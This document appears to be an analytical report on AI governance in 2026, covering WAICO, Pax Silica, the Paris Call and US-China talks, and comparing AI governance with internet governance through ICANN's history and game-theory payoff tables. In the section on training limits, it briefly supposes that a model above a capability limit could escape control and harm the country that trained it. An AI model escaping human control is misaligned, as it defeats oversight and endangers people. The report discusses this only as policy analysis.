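Poorer countries have practical reasons to join WAICO. Many African governments distrust the Global Partnership on AI, a 47-member group linked to the OECD, because they think Western states dominate it. They also had little influence on the American and European rules that affect what they can buy. WAICO requires only the Council's approval for membership, and it offers training and technology. A government can accept these without adopting Chinese rules at home, though having Chinese equipment and staff trained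 on Chinese systems may make those rules the easiest to follow later.

### Pax Silica, Paris and the US-China talks

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, rare earths and other materials for AI. Ten new partners joined at its summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, including Germany, the EU, Argentina and Kazakhstan. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement in favour of AI growth. US funding will cover up to three projects, worth $1 million to $50 million each. One planned project would verify the origin of chips and minerals and speed up their shipment, starting with Panama's ports.

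Like Trager and colleagues' certification plan, Pax Silica could use trade to attract members, but it does not require them to meet safety standards. Several participants in Tanner and colleagues' discussion asked what Pax Silica had to offer, since it had published no plan. After the events of June, many signatories wanted assurances that they would keep access to American models.

France gathered a smaller group for the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, announced on 9 November 2026. Its signatories included Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign. The countries where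 the signatory companies operate can still bind them by law, which matters more than the Call.

The United States and China have preferred to talk directly. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account was that AI should always remain under human control.

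The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement after the talks included this. The agreement would go further than the one Xi and President Biden reached in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Without a written text, neither side can easily show that the other has broken the agreement.

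### Blocs with overlapping members

A Chinese research institute cited in PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* describes two diverging paths, an open one led by China and an American one based on export controls and exclusive groups. But some countries work with both sides. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO treaty three weeks later. Kenya is a founding member of WAICO and also tests models with American and British institutes. Brazil belongs to both WAICO and the Global Partnership on AI. These governments are evidently trying to benefit from both sides, and the commitments are light enough to allow it.

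Chip supply divides countries more sharply than diplomacy does, but into different groups. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, three of the five countries that BIS added to its licensing rule in November, are founding members of WAICO. But Singapore, which BIS also added, was one of the first signatories of Pax Silica. BIS said it was acting on the risk of resale to China, and the list is consistent with that.

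None of this yet divides authority between states and shared bodies. States keep the power to license, ban and fine, and no international AI body can overrule them or withhold anything they need. The outside rules that companies and smaller countries must follow still come from Washington and Brussels, not from an international body. The United States' position in AI resembles the one it held over the internet's root zone before 2016, but it has used its power over AI more forcefully. It never removed a country's domain for political reasons, whereas in June 2026 a US government letter led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide.

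On 23 November 2026 Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue it. The Global Dialogue next meets in May 2027, and the General Assembly has not yet authorised a later session. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise doubted that the UN could achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems, such as incidents involving models with published weights. The UN panel's report estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, so a framework that those two governments did not accept would not cover most of that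 computing power.

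## 2023 to 2026: the argument over whether AI resembles the internet

Few of the people now writing rules for AI have worked on internet governance. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a professor of internet policy who writes for DENIC, found only one internet specialist, co-chair Maria Ressa, among the 40 members of the UN's scientific panel on AI. He found almost as little AI expertise on the group that advises the Internet Governance Forum. In May 2026 a European internet conference proposed that the two bodies exchange non-voting members, but the bodies have only begun to discuss it. The argument over what AI governance could borrow from the internet has therefore taken place mostly among internet specialists.

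### The case for carrying the principles over

According to Kleinwächter, many people in the internet community think the principles the NETmundial conference adopted in 2014, such as openness, transparency and participation by every affected group, should also apply to AI, because AI could not exist without the internet. They accept that AI brings new problems, but would adapt the principles instead of starting again.

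Pielemeier, Hickok and Kakkar (2026), in *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, compared the procedures of internet and AI governance, not the technologies. Two of them work for the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies, human rights groups, investors and academics. They credited the World Summit on the Information Society with bringing in civil society and tying digital policy to development, which gave poorer countries a reason to take part. They also thought the summit was wise not to attempt a treaty or put technical standards under the UN. They said the AI Dialogue should use the Internet Governance Forum's network of national and regional meetings instead of building its own.

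They criticised the summit for producing little action, and asked the Dialogue to seek public commitments and track whether governments and companies keep them. This is hard to reconcile with their praise for the summit's loose structure. Governments can easily join a forum that cannot make decisions because it requires nothing of them, but for the same reason it has little influence on what they do afterwards.

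At a workshop in June 2025, Renata Mielli, the coordinator of Brazil's internet steering committee, discussed which of the committee's ten principles for the internet also apply to AI (captions in IGF's *Bridging Internet and AI Governance From Theory to Practice*, 2025). She thought that freedom, human rights and democratic governance carried over, but that net neutrality did not, because it governs how telecommunications companies treat traffic and AI itself is never neutral. She also thought AI needed a principle missing from the list, a duty to explain how a system reaches its results. Roxana Radu, another speaker, said that internet specialists learned over decades to collect no more personal data than they need, but that AI developers have ignored this lesson and collect data in case a machine later finds a use for it.

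William Drake, who took part in the World Summit disputes, told the workshop that companies and governments might have no reason to adopt such principles. He did not expect American and Chinese AI companies to join an "AI engineering task force" and hum their support for voluntary standards, as engineers do at the IETF. He asked which parts of AI absolutely require countries to coordinate. Telephone networks had to connect and radio stations had to avoid interfering with each other, so even hostile states had to agree on rules.

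### The missing root

In February 2026 Chris McElroy, a consultant who had taken part in ICANN's working groups, put a list of questions to other internet specialists. In *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*, McElroy observed that ICANN manages a root that must be unique, while AI has no root, and asked whether this made AI easier or harder to govern.

Mok, in *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*, argued that internet governance and AI governance are too different for either to be a model for the other. Domain names and IP addresses have to be unique, so an organisation must keep track of them, and fees from domain names pay for it. AI has no comparable resource. Most people see it as an application that runs on the internet, and they want several competing versions. In the 1990s people aspired to "one world, one Internet", but Mok doubts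 that any sane person wants "one world, one AI". People associate "internet sovereignty" with shutdowns, while many governments see AI sovereignty as a way to protect their independence and languages.

Mok sits on the board of the Internet Society and helps choose ICANN's directors, so he had no motive to play down the internet as a model. He does want AI governance to borrow one practice from it, sharing power with people outside governments and large companies. He thinks this will be harder than it was in the 1990s because governments and companies already dominate AI. Mok replied "In AI, we have China" when McElroy asked how to stop one country from dominating AI as the United States had dominated ICANN.

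Mark Datysgeld, commenting on McElroy's article, explained why it matters politically that AI has no equivalent of the internet's root. Because everyone had to use the same root, whoever controlled it had some power over everyone. With AI, people who dislike a developer's policy can copy another model's published weights, retrain them and run them independently. He suggested the supply of chips, the main distribution platforms and legal compliance as possible chokepoints for AI.

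One reply to Mok is that AI can need some common arrangements without needing a single root. Aircraft makers and airlines compete, but pilots and air traffic controllers still need a shared language. Mok's argument rules out a single authority over AI but leaves open which functions countries should share.

### ICANN's record as a warning

Sophia Bekele, the DotConnectAfrica founder who lost .africa, answered Mok in her March 2026 CircleID article by citing ICANN's independent reviews, in which she complained that applicants had won their cases and gained little. She also cited the dispute over .persiangulf. By her account, it ended in January 2026, after eleven years and more than $274,000 in arbitrators' fees, because the company that brought the claim had ceased to exist in 2018 and nobody had noticed. Bekele concluded that an AI body should not copy ICANN. She argued that it should be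 able to examine its staff's actions as well as its board's decisions, that it should hear the kinds of evidence that ICANN's procedures excluded, and that poorer countries should help write its rules.

Mok replied that she had misread him, since he had also said that ICANN could not be a model for AI. They disagree about how much civil society's place in ICANN is worth. In the questions, McElroy had called that place "decorative". Bekele argues that it was not even decorative, because ICANN repeatedly excluded civil society although civil society had won on the merits. Mok conceded that on his most cynical days he does not completely object to the word, but said that ICANN at least included civil society from the start, which AI governance has not done. Bekele saw progress in the declaration that 88 signatories endorsed at India's AI summit in February 2026. Mok was unimpressed because governments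 had made the promises without enough participation from anyone else.

Bekele's warning matters most for an AI body with real power. A company that loses a domain name can usually do business under another. Under jurisdictional certification, an international body would certify countries' oversight of AI, and wrongly refusing a country could close foreign markets to all its AI companies. Those companies would need a quick hearing and a remedy, and ICANN's arbitrators can seldom give either.

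### Mueller's doubts about states and the UN

Milton Mueller thinks better of ICANN. In his 2025 book on the end of American control, he calls independent management of the registries "clearly preferable to the alternatives", according to Georgia Tech's *How a Decades-Old Tech Battle Remains as Relevant Today as Ever*. He warns against leaving AI to governments because they tend to turn technology into a weapon or use it for surveillance. He also suggests considering industry self-regulation and new transnational bodies.

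Mueller also doubts that governments could control AI within their borders. When Hendrix suggested that AI would make governments want more control, Mueller answered that published models undermine that control. A government may want to keep out the Chinese model DeepSeek, but anyone can copy it. Datysgeld makes the same point, noting that existing models already do a wide range of tasks on a home computer with an ordinary graphics card, and that copies of their weights are stored on hard drives all over the world.

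Hendrix objected that many governments are pursuing AI sovereignty anyway. Mueller agreed, but he expects them to learn that it does not work. Events in 2026 partly support both. The United States could force the worldwide withdrawal of two models in June because one American company held the weights, and it can restrict chips because they are physical goods. Neither power extends to models that people have already downloaded. Governments therefore have considerable control over who runs AI on a large scale, but very little over what someone does with an older model at home.

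Mueller is harsher about the UN. He told Hendrix that it has never been relevant to the main debates on digital policy, and will not be until powerful states choose to use it for a treaty. The American rejection of UN governance of AI supports his view. Pielemeier and colleagues would reply that a forum without power can still give poorer countries a hearing, which they seldom get in Washington or Brussels.

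Mueller does not offer a complete alternative. He told Hendrix that a better balance would not come from the nation state, seemed unlikely to come from agreement among states, and probably could not come from private institutions either, because they cannot impose hard rules on some activities. That judgement may be too general, since some rules need much less enforcement than others.

### When leaving hurts the leaver

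Political scientists use "regime" for the rules and institutions through which states make decisions together. Arthur Stein, in *Coordination and Collaboration* (1982), distinguished two problems that give states a reason to have one. In a coordination problem, everyone gains by following the same rule. In a collaboration problem, everyone gains if all comply, but each gains more by breaking the rule while the others keep it.

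The root zone is a coordination problem. Suppose countries A and B each choose between the existing root and a new one. In each cell below, the first number is A's benefit and the second is B's. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

| | B uses the existing root | B uses a new root |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses the existing root** | 4, 4 | 1, 1 |
| **A uses a new root** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

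If A leaves alone, its benefit falls from 4 to 1. Both could move together and get 3 each, a little less than before because switching uses up some of the benefit, but neither would move first. If they had already moved, neither would go back alone, so the existing arrangement tends to last even if another would be as good.

When many countries are connected, one that leaves loses far more than any of the others. Suppose each of 193 countries gains 1 for every other country its people can reach. A country that leaves by itself drops from 192 to 0, while each of the others drops from 192 to 191. A shared body then has no need to punish anyone. Stein calls such a regime self-enforcing, meaning that leaving immediately harms the country that leaves, even if no other country retaliates. Leaving in secret is pointless, so a state that leaves does so openly, to press the others into a different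 arrangement.

### When secret breach pays

A limit on dangerous training is different. Suppose A and B agree not to train AI models above a certain capability until they know how to control them.

| | B keeps the limit | B secretly breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A secretly breaks it** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma between two governments. Each gains 1 by breaking the limit, whatever the other does, so both break it and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 by keeping it.

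Inspection can make compliance the better choice for a government if the probability *p* of catching a breach, multiplied by the penalty *F*, is greater than the gain of 1 from the breach. With a penalty of 2, inspectors must catch more than half of all breaches, and with a penalty of 5, slightly more than a fifth. If training becomes cheaper and harder to detect, the penalty has to rise, but heavy penalties are difficult to impose on the United States or China.

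Stein observed that arms control agreements therefore have to define cheating exactly and provide a way to detect it. People who deal with each other repeatedly sometimes cooperate without such provisions, but he thought states could rarely rely on this, because the stakes are so high that each fears being the only one to comply.

The payoffs in the table depend on what governments believe about the danger. Suppose both think that a model above the limit could escape control and harm the country that trained it, so that breaking the limit alone is worth 2 instead of 4. A now prefers to keep the limit as long as B does. If A expects B to break it, A still breaks it too, because that is worth 2 and keeping the limit alone is worth 1. Stein calls this an assurance problem. His example is extradition, where some states want a treaty only to be sure that the other side will also hand over fugitives.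 The two governments would still want to monitor each other but would have less need for penalties. Convincing evidence of danger could therefore make a limit much easier to keep.

If each government instead cares only about being ahead, the two have no common interest in a limit. A's lead over B is 0 if both keep the limit or both break it, 3 if only A breaks it, and minus 3 if only B does, so both keeping it is worth no more to either government than both breaking it. Officials who describe AI as a race between the United States and China are close to this view, and no inspection agency could persuade them that a limit was worth having.

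### When everyone wants one standard but not the same one

Many standards fall between these two cases. Suppose A and B both want a common method of testing AI models, but each prefers its own because its companies already use it.

| | B uses A's method | B uses B's method |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses A's method** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **A uses B's method** | 0, 0 | 2, 4 |

Both do better using the same method, whichever it is, than using different ones. Once they have settled on one, neither gains by switching, so the standard needs no enforcement. Choosing it is difficult because each has a reason to hold out, and if both do, each gets a payoff of 1.

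Krasner, in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), argued that disputes over radio, satellites and telephones were mostly of this kind. In his account, states were arguing over who would gain more from cooperation. Power decided the outcome, and the rules changed as the distribution of power changed. Scholars of regimes, using tools borrowed from economics, had concentrated instead on information and monitoring. Stein illustrates the choice between rules with two cars at a crossroads. Letting Cadillacs go before Volkswagens would prevent collisions, but the Cadillac driver would always go first. Stein calls this kind of rule "coordination for the powerful". Letting the car on the right go first would also prevent collisions, and each driver would get a turn.

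The American political scientist Daniel Drezner built a theory of global regulation on the same game in works of 2004 and 2007. In Cato Unbound (2007) he called agreement among the great powers necessary and sufficient for effective global governance. He defines great powers as governments with large markets, because multinational companies tend to adopt the rules of their biggest customers. If these governments and most others agree, they adopt a common standard. If the great powers agree but weaker countries resist, the great powers set rules in a smaller club and press the rest to follow. If the great powers disagree and each has allies, rival standards appear. If opinions are scattered more widely, governments sign what he calls "sham" standards, which nobody can enforce.

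Drezner (2022), in *Why Global Platform Governance is a Sham*, added two points that matter for AI. Any truly global rule now needs China's agreement, and switching to a common standard sometimes costs more than the standard is worth. Travellers would like one electrical socket worldwide, but no country will rewire itself for that. In the table, if switching to the other's method lowered each government's payoff by 2, it would get 0 for giving way and 1 for keeping its own, so separate standards would be the sensible outcome.

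Mueller had objected to the theory in the Internet Governance Project's *Drezner Muffs Internet Governance* (2007). The European Union and the United States split over ICANN at the World Summit, so by Drezner's reasoning the Europeans should have backed a rival root, but they did not. The payoff tables suggest that Europe was like a government using the other's method, getting 2 when it wanted 4, and that a separate root would have given it only 1. Drezner's theory predicts rival standards too readily when separation would do as much harm as it would with the root.

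### Sorting five functions for AI

None of these writers applied the tables to AI, but the tables give an answer to Drake's question about where coordination is necessary.

Agent identifiers, the names AI agents use to find one another, are the part of AI most like the internet's root zone. If two companies' agents had the same name, an order could go to the wrong one, and a company whose identifier others did not recognise would lose business at once. A shared body could keep the list without having to enforce it against honest users, but it would still need certificates and the courts to deal with impostors, who gain by using someone else's name. Any one list would have less power than the root, because an agent can appear in several.

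Such a list would not need government backing either. According to Mueller, the internet's basic protocols, TCP/IP, won because researchers and companies adopted software that worked, although the Europeans and even the US Commerce Department had promoted a rival called OSI. Vint Cerf, who helped design TCP/IP and now works for Google, told the IGF workshop that companies also have a legal motive to connect their agents carefully, because clear records of which agent did what would help settle who is liable when something goes wrong.

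Evaluation methods fit the table with the two testing methods. Governments and companies gain when they can compare results, so a shared method could last without enforcement once they had chosen it. They would argue over whose method to use, and the first guidance from the network of government institutes builds mainly on an American draft. The institutes have partly followed Stein's fairer rule by taking turns leading exercises. But honest scores need someone independent to run the tests, because a developer could raise its score by secretly training its model on the test questions.

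With incident alerts, too, agreeing on a common format is easier than getting governments to send them. A common format takes little effort, and nobody gains by using a different one. But suppose a government gains 2 from receiving an alert and loses 1, through embarrassment and legal trouble, from sending one. If both governments send alerts, each gains 1. If only one does, it loses 1 and the silent government gains 2, so each does better by staying silent, just as each does better by secretly breaking an agreement on training. Aviation has less of this problem because a government can hardly hide a crash. A shared body for AI could probably rely on goodwill for warnings about criminals who misuse models, since those warnings embarrass the sender least. To learn about countries' and companies' own failures, it would need a legal duty to report and a way to discover omissions.

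A limit on training could not hold without enforcement as long as governments view it the way the second table describes. It would need inspectors with access to data centres, and penalties heavy enough to deter even the largest countries. The closest precedents are in arms control, and ICANN's experience offers little guidance. If governments came to fear AI models more than they feared falling behind, inspection might be enough without penalties.

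Rules for local use, such as whether a Brazilian bank may use AI to judge loan applications, mostly need no shared body. Brazil's choice does not harm Kenya, just as one country's law on gambling sites does not affect another's root server. Drezner's theory suggests that a worldwide code would be a sham, because governments disagree too much about what AI should be allowed to do. Another speaker at the IGF workshop, whom the captions call only Alejandro, pointed out that many such rules already exist. Medical device regulators, for example, could extend their existing rules to devices that use AI. Large markets will still influence small ones, because companies may apply the strictest rules everywhere.

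### Who would give up control

Before 2016 the United States held a contract over the internet's root, a list that everyone needed. Nobody has comparable control over AI as a whole. The American government comes closest through its licences for advanced chips, but it depends on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands and Japan, and it has a strong competitor. The companies with the best closed models decide who may use them, though governments can fine or restrict those companies. Comparable control does exist in a few narrow areas. For example, the US government pays for CVE, the worldwide list of software flaws, much as it once oversaw the root.

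The internet's root zone was unusual because the United States could hardly use its power over it. Mueller wrote for the Internet Governance Project in 2007 that if Washington had overruled ICANN at will, the companies that had invested in ICANN's procedures would have left and the system would have collapsed. By 2014 holding that power was causing the United States growing diplomatic problems. The government still had a good reason to keep it, because ICANN might misuse its independence or other governments might capture it.

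The conditions on the transition made the government more willing to give up control. Suppose keeping control does the government 3 units of political damage, control is worth 1, and the expected harm from a bad successor is 4. The government loses 3 by keeping control and 1 + 4 = 5 by giving it up, so it keeps control. If conditions reduce the expected harm to 1, it loses only 2 by giving up control, so it does. NTIA's refusal to accept a government-led successor had this effect, and so did the new bylaws. In the interview with Hendrix, Mueller praised the government for making reform a condition of giving up control.

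Timing also mattered. ICANN's community won the power to remove the board while the board still wanted something from Washington. Safeguards are easiest to win from a powerful body before it becomes independent.

Conditions of this kind could work for AI where control brings its holder little benefit. CVE, the catalogue of software vulnerabilities, is a good candidate, since the United States gains little from being its only funder and other countries fear that the contract will lapse. Anthropic and Google have already given up formal control of their agent protocols, MCP and A2A, by handing them to foundations. A protocol becomes more valuable to its inventor when competitors trust it enough to use it. But the companies set the terms of the transfers, and users got nothing comparable to the ICANN community's power to remove its board.

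For chips and the strongest models, the same calculation favors keeping control. If control is worth 8 and the burden of keeping it is 3, giving it up would be a loss even if the successor were certain to behave well. The United States is using its control of chips to slow a rival, and the rival's progress makes that control seem more valuable. The burden could also grow. After the American restrictions on two models in June 2026, some foreign firms turned to Chinese models. If enough customers did so, Washington might accept limits on its discretion to win them back. It would be more likely to promise allies reliable access than to hand the decision to an international body.

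Companies might instead accept a shared body to avoid harsher treatment by governments. Alejandro asked the IGF workshop why OpenAI, Google or Meta would agree to limit themselves and sit at the table with customers and possible competitors. He said domain companies had done so because they feared the US government would otherwise impose strong competition rules. AI companies have a similar reason only where a government can credibly threaten them with something worse than a shared body, as the European Union can with its fines.
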